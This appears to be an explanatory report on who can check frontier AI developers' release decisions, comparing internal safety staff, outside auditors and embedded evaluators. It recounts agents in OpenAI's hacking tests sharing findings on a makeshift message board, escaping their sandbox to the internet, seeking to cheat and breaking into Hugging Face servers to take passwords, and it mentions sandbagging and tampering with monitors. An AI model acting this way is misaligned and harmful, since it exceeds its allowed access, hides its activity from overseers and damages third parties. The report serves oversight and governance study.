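# Internal safety staff, outside auditors and embedded evaluators: who can restrain an AI developer

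## How AI companies decide to release a model, and what a check on them must do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do at the time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). For the most part, the company that builds a model also judges whether it is safe enough to use and sell, so the same people are responsible for the harm it might do and the revenue it will bring. Proposals for checking that judgement differ mostly over whether the checker should be an employee of the company, an outside firm, an outside evaluator working inside the company, a journalist or a government official.

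### The life of a model

A company first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well. Next comes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In this phase the model already acts as well as writes. It runs code inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep its actions away from the outside world. Someone with the authority could refuse to start a training run or stop it halfway. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

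Testing overlaps with training. Staff run evaluations, structured tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers may switch off the safeguards customers would meet, so a model can be at its most dangerous while the company is still measuring it. Outside organisations also run tests, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most have worked through an API, the interface through which an outside program sends a model requests and gets answers back. Bad results at this stage could lead the company to delay, retrain or shelve the model.

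Internal deployment comes next, when the company uses its own model, often well before any customer sees it. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and use them to automate parts of AI research. To stop a model at this stage, someone would have to deny it access to the company's systems or limit what it may do in them. But no event marks the point at which to make that decision, and some models are never released outside the company, so they never have a launch date that someone must approve.

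Most people who ask whether a model is safe are thinking of the decision to release it to the public, which is also the clearest chance to say no. After release, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy.

### What companies have promised in advance

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what it will do if it finds them, and what should make it stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which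 compares the texts.

Companies usually rely on a tripwire. They name a capability threshold, test whether a model is near it, and promise stronger security and safeguards if it is. OpenAI's version has two levels. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company should halt. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) do both, and Cohere does neither.

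Under a framework of this kind, the company makes nearly every judgement itself. It picks the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still set their own thresholds. Promises to bring in outsiders tend to include conditions that let the company decline to do so. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's for third-party tests "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues quote both phrases in a footnote.

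### Who might do the checking

Internal safety staff are employees whose job is to assess and reduce the risks of the company's models. OpenAI, for instance, has a Safety Advisory Group that approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm) that its thresholds are based on. Safety staff may hold halt authority, the recognised power to delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release, or they may only be able to advise someone who does. The board oversees them, and OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee.

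An outside auditor is an independent organisation that checks a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, much as an accounting firm checks its books. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require large developers to hire one every year.

Watchdogs are civil-society groups, researchers and journalists who work without a contract or permission, using leaks, public documents and their own research. They sometimes uncover incidents that a company has kept quiet about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that researchers had uncovered one such incident at OpenAI, whose agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to it.

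Regulators act with the authority of law, or at least of the government. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the US government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks. Fortune (2026) reported that this vetting could take up to a month and would happen before public release, so it would come late in a model's development.

That leaves the embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who works in the company's offices with access close to an employee's. In public debate, "embedded" can also describe a safety specialist whom the company employs and seats among the engineers building a model, but that person is internal safety staff. The company can promote or dismiss its own specialist, while an embedded evaluator has another employer to go back to and, under most proposals, a right to publish. METR piloted the role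 in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents.

### What any of them would need

To restrain a company, an overseer must see the problem, be willing and free to report it, and have the power to make the company act on the report.

What an evaluator can see depends partly on access. A tester who can only send questions to a nearly finished model learns how it answers, but not whether the company's monitors are switched on, what permissions the company's internal agents have, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Charnock and colleagues' central argument for embedded evaluators is that the risks depend on live systems and working habits, which a company cannot easily package and send to outsiders.

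Reporting depends on incentives as much as on rules. Employees may fear harming their careers or losing their shares, and an auditor may want the company to renew its contract. Even an overseer with no such worries may have signed a confidentiality agreement or have to let the company edit the findings. Who receives the report also matters. Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more power, such as a senior manager, the board or a government body, so that it doesn't stop with the manager who caused it.

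A check on an AI company needs the power to make the company act, a requirement that is the easiest to overlook in discussions of outside testing. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The missing tools Bogen lists include measurement standards, channels for telling outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the check found. Another form of this power is a default hold, a rule that a release cannot proceed until a named person or body has approved it. Without some such power, a company can accept an overseer's report and release the model without acting on the findings.

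These needs conflict. Employees see the most, but they also have the most to lose by talking. Journalists can publish what they like, but they have to find the information first. A regulator with strong legal powers may know only what the company has filed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. It had denied the agents internet access, but had left off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents used an internal software service as a message board to share discoveries, found a way onto the internet and looked for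 ways to cheat on the test. By 13 July they had run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken passwords and some private data, without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents, and OpenAI disclosed their role publicly on 21 July.

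A check at release would have missed this. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the models involved, which drove most of the attack, as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, also took part, but a test of the finished product could mislead. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software in place, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so an outsider testing the product would have seen far less of it.

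OpenAI missed some, but not all, of what the agents were doing. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Much earlier, in late May, an internal team had observed both an agent's message-board activity and forbidden internet access. When the overloaded software service crashed in early July, the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

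So the warning existed inside the company about six weeks before the break-in but did not reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But better routing of warnings might not have been enough. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, the executives received some warnings and chose not to act on them.

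### The autumn of 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident as a main reason for slowing AI development and wanted the evaluators to examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. By 15 September OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

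On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reported that its controls include outside evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. The legislation would require both Anthropic and its competitors to do what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

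## The case for safety staff inside the company with the power to stop a release

Long before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, both companies employed people to assess their models' risks, and both had written down who could refuse a release. Some people would build on this by giving internal safety staff firm authority to call a halt, so that the people who find a problem can also stop the work causing it.

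### What someone on the inside can do

Insiders tend to notice problems first, as OpenAI's staff did when they saw the agents' message board. They didn't have to negotiate a contract or ask for access, because they were already running the systems where the odd behaviour appeared.

Internal safety staff also know how the company's systems work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about auditors employed by the company. Auditors who work close to the engineers for a long time learn how a safety process runs in practice, and they are still there later to check whether the engineers made the promised fixes. The company can also show them its most sensitive material without sending it outside its secure systems. Safety researchers on staff have the same advantages.

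The best argument for internal safety staff may be that they can act during training and internal deployment, before an outsider has a finished product to test. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and used the time to tighten the security of its research environments, attack them to find gaps, and extend its monitoring.

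Internal safety staff can also change what the company builds. Outside auditors can report that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but someone else has to fix the problem. An internal team can filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict access to vetted customers, or have another model monitor its use. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists all of these as possible safeguards.

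None of this guarantees that an insider will stop anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Much depends on the staff's powers, which differ widely in the companies' own documents.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

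The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. For each launch that the Preparedness Framework covers, it reviews reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and on the planned safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

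The SAG's recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can accept or reject it and makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The framework has no rule on removing a member early, but a chief executive who wanted to replace a cautious member could wait for the term to end. OpenAI also states explicitly that the SAG cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it.

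So the SAG cannot stop a release itself. Its advice might still be awkward to ignore, since OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Colleagues could therefore find out if an executive overrode the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group's legal standing is weaker still. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this policy. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the policy omits the SAG's duties to approve threat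 models, decide when a model has crossed a threshold and judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Those duties appear only in the voluntary framework.

There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI still has a team doing the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

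### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The people at OpenAI with real authority to stop a release are on the board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The original nonprofit kept control. It alone can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Before the change took effect, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed it and got OpenAI to accept conditions.

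The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most important of these for safety. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

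Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. It reported that Kolter saw the job as broad, covering concerns from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in a September 2024 resolution. The memorandum names Kolter as chair and keeps the chair off the corporation's board, but it has no rule on who may remove a chair and no provision for the chief executive to override the committee. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority but does not need the state's consent. If the two sides disagree about what OpenAI agreed to, they go to a court in San Francisco.

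This is strong on paper, but four part-time directors have to supervise a very large company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to helping them. The overlap between the two boards is a further weakness. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the corporation's board within a year. Ten months in, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not on the corporation's board.

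It is also unclear what the committee can halt before a release. It oversees both development and deployment, but its explicit power to halt applies to releases, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, so whether the committee could have stopped those tests probably depends on contractual language that the public hasn't seen. The committee has used its authority over releases, formally requesting a delay twice, according to Kolter's court testimony.

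### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic gives an employee a more direct role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer also reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The company writes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether its risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

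The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must approve a release, the officer can block it, but if the chief executive can go ahead alone, the officer is only an adviser. The first reading fits the text better, because the officer's listed duties include approving these decisions, but a power to stop releases that rests on an inference could be fragile. The policy also has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who presumably had more influence than an ordinary employee.

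There are also gaps in timing, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. By then, its staff may have been using the model for weeks, and the officer might well have objected without outsiders knowing.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above the officer. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors, although a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. For most safety decisions, the trustees learn only the outcome, because the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk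 Report before sending it to them and the board.

The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by "marginal risk", arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report, which creates a narrow default hold. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust's greatest power is probably still its indirect power to choose directors, who can replace a chief executive.

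### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind divides this job among several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate" governance bodies had to review and approve the response plan. Its examples were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Councils that must approve a plan have more power than advisers, but that version had no rules on who appointed or removed council members, or on what happened if a senior executive disagreed with them.

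Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. Under Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, staff make a recommendation, and the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft's staff therefore have much the same role as OpenAI's SAG.

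At OpenAI, the people closest to the models can only advise, and the directors who can block a release rely on others to tell them what is happening. Anthropic's officer comes closest to having both knowledge of the models and the power to block a release, if the generous reading of the policy is right. Directors at other companies need some other way to find out whether the safety process works.

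### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have a standard way to divide responsibility for risk, known as the three lines model. The first line is the operating teams, who make and sell the product and must manage the risks they create. The second is a risk function, whose specialists set rules for the operating teams, monitor their work and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are doing what they claim and reports to the board.

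At an AI company, the operating teams are the researchers who train a model and the engineers who turn it into a product. The SAG and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belong to the risk function. Internal audit is harder to find. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Existing checks mostly covered particular model capabilities and ordinary information security.

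An internal auditor would not decide whether to release a model. The job is to find out whether the people who do decide are getting accurate information, and whether their decisions take effect. Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its filters hold up under attack. This gets closest to the danger, but it needs scarce experts, and the findings go stale quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards.
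- **The systems around it.** Auditors check whether logs capture the right events, whether alerts lead to action and whether the response team can contain an incident. Much of the method comes from ordinary IT auditing, and the findings last longer.
- **Governance.** Auditors check who made a decision, what they knew and whether escalation works. This is the cheapest kind of audit and the least disruptive.

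A company could pass a governance audit and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers used them to break in.

An audit might have helped OpenAI in the spring of 2026. An auditor examining its systems could have asked whether the monitors were running on the hacking tests, and would have learned that they were not. An auditor examining governance could have asked who would be told if an agent reached the internet. Both questions are routine, and an auditor can ask them without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous.

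A chief audit executive normally runs the function, and the board approves the audit plan. Gomez and colleagues lean towards keeping that executive in-house and hiring outside specialists for specific jobs. An all-employee team looks like a company "marking one's own homework", and staff who helped design a safeguard shouldn't audit it until some time has passed. Handing everything to an outside firm means sharing more secrets. But even in the mixed arrangement, outsiders can depend on insiders for their information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect much of the sensitive evidence.

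Speed is another difficulty. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major AI models were arriving about every 110 days. An annual finding might therefore describe a model the company had already replaced twice. They suggest adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after a safety incident or a release that skipped a required sign-off. More frequent audits also mean more interviews and requests for documents, which take safety staff away from their own work.

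Some of this is being introduced. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, though it doesn't specify who does the checking. Anthropic has committed to having a third party review, roughly once a year, whether it followed its own main procedures, though the review will not cover whether its decisions were good.

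### When the halt is a mistake

If safety staff can stop any release and they block a model that was safe, the company loses revenue and its customers wait longer for something useful. Many people in AI safety worry more that a less careful company may take the lead.

Anthropic now shares this view. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quoted Kaplan as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

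This argument is uncomfortable for an employee with the power to stop a release, because a safety officer who looked only at the company's own model could do the job perfectly and still leave the world in more danger.

But most halts would be temporary or limited in scope. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning delayed it by two weeks, about an eighth of the 110-day gap between major models. Its largest training run was paused for longer but had restarted by the end of August. The SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can, so it will often recommend extra safeguards or a smaller group of users. A company can also end a mistaken delay, but it can't recall weights it has published or reverse an attack its model has already carried out. Delaying a safe model is therefore usually a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one. That might not be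 true if two companies were racing to automate their own research, because a lead of a few weeks could grow.

A company can also use competition as an excuse whenever stopping is inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's new policy does limit the excuse. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead on highly capable models, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own fall short. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous release, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, avoids a meaningful increase in overall risk, tells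 the public, and stays more protective than the rival.

The best idea here is probably Anthropic's rule that the board and the trust must approve an argument from marginal risk. A safety officer has no special knowledge of how far along a competitor is, and a chief executive has a strong incentive to exaggerate it, so it makes sense for the officer to judge the model and leave competitors' progress to someone else. However, the rule's value depends on when the argument plays a "major role", which Anthropic's policy does not define.

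### Who gave them the right?

The authority to stop a release also gives a lot of power to very few people. Kolter's committee has four members whom the public did not elect, and it can stop a release that passes every test OpenAI has set. The two delays it requested became public through testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain still lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. Many people would object if a government agency could hold back a widely useful technology without giving reasons.

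Safety staff are unelected, but so is the chief executive, who would make the decision if they lost this power and who answers to fewer colleagues. The power to stop a release is also narrower than the power to approve one, since no one can use it to put a dangerous model into the world. Stopping a release can still do harm. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws deprives the people who fix them of a useful tool.

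The companies have made their internal bodies somewhat accountable. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. Its staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a board member must receive any breach report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected, wrote the authority of OpenAI's committee into the conditions they set for the company.

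OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group shows how accountability can go wrong, because it answers to the chief executive, the person it most needs to be able to refuse. Letting the company appeal a halt to the board would keep the safety staff accountable without returning the decision to whoever wanted the release. The public would still have to rely on the company's account of what its safety staff had found.

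## The case for independent outside auditors

An outside auditor could check a company's account of its own safety against private evidence, then tell everyone else how far to trust it.

### What makes it an audit

In the strict sense, an audit checks a specific claim, though people often use the word for any outside test. The claim might be "our safeguards stop this model from helping a novice make a pathogen". The auditor needs a standard that defines how well the safeguards must work, and evidence from tests, records and interviews. The auditor then gives an opinion, a formal judgement on whether the claim holds up and how confident the auditor is.

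A model evaluation can supply some of the evidence for an audit. An evaluator might find that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, but that result doesn't show whether two failures are too many, or whether customers get the version the evaluator tested.

A compliance reviewer checks whether a company followed a rule. Anthropic's planned yearly review of its own procedures is close to this. A company with a weak safety framework could pass such a review every year. An auditor may check compliance too, but also has to find out whether the company's safety claims are true.

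### Why the checker should come from outside

The simplest argument is that companies shouldn't judge their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure on a company's safety team to test less or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Even without that pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Outsiders have already caught safety problems that developers missed. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found such problems when they tested models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

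Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by a government agency.

Outside auditors can also compare companies. Developers set their own danger thresholds, so it is hard to tell from their reports which are more careful. An auditor who worked with several developers could apply the same criteria to each, notice weaknesses they share, and recommend to one a safeguard that works well at another.

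Outside audits would also help people who have to rely on a model they can't examine. A hospital choosing an AI system can't inspect how the developer trained it, and an insurer can't easily price a risk that nobody has measured. A careless developer can currently make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and a credible audit would let buyers tell them apart.

An auditor has no authority to halt a developer's work, so its power would come from business customers and insurers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* suggests that they could push companies into audits even if no law required them. Customers can refuse to buy an unaudited product, but they have little say over models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers, such as Safe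 Superintelligence, barely sell anything, and they doubt that markets alone would be enough.

Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts to do the auditing themselves and to keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. They propose that private organisations do the audits while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. Three American states have laid the groundwork for such audits in law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

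### Where the idea came from

Academics and campaign groups were auditing algorithms well before anyone proposed auditing a frontier AI company as a whole. Much of this early auditing was ad hoc. Later, researchers surveyed the field, designed audit procedures that companies could use internally, and borrowed methods from financial auditing. Others suggested separate audits of a company's governance, its models and the products built on them.

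Researchers also debated how much access outside auditors need. Many auditors had only black-box access: they could send a system questions and read its answers, but could not look inside it. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper, argued that rigorous audits require more than this.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as an unusually action-oriented think tank. It would run some pilot audits, but its main aim was to make auditing possible for others.

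### Auditing the company instead of the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out the same month, with contributors from more than two dozen organisations. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

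The most important part of the proposal is that auditors should examine the whole company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the same shift away from single models. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor studies the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
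- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The public product has good security, but an intruder could steal the model's weights from the company's research systems.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, an audit of ChatGPT would probably have missed the unreleased prototype involved, and testing one agent at a time might not have revealed the danger of agents sharing discoveries.

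### The four assurance levels

A short audit with limited access can't justify much confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how much an auditor has checked, and therefore how far a sceptical reader should trust the auditor's opinion. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are inadequate.

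| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with safeguards on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Several systems, with a partial view of their internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
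| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; internal communications about safety; any process or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus the hardware itself, tamper-evident logs and facilities inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

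At Level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, try to break the safeguards and read the documents they receive. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. To learn how the company really makes decisions, they compare its release checklists and escalation logs with what staff tell them in interviews.

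Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch lies as well as mistakes. At Level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body can inspect their work. Level 4 borrows from arms control. Several independent teams would check the same company, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think countries might eventually need this much certainty to trust each other's promises, such as in an agreement between the United States and China.

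Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. The harder problem is that the methods for the top levels didn't exist in January 2026. They thought Level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

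The levels should also help prevent a misunderstanding that has long existed in accounting. Many people think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception. An AI company could exploit the same misunderstanding by advertising that it had "passed an audit" after three weeks of API tests.

The proposal adds two rules that would give an opinion more force. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. An opinion should also lapse or drop to a lower level when the company makes a major change to the system. The board and senior executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

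### What outside testing lacked

Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. The few who saw a model before its release rarely had more than a few weeks with it, and sometimes had only days. Their reports described a model at one moment, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting anyone test them again.

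Companies also limited how many requests testers could send, changed the model halfway through a test, or swapped in a weaker version without notice when their computers were busy. They often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the test questions. Such training could make a future model look safer than it was.

Almost all of this work was about models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Testers worked under confidential contracts that differed from one company to the next, and Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. Meta, Mistral and xAI had used outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

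A few examples were better. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. But METR critiqued an argument Anthropic had written rather than building its own case.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

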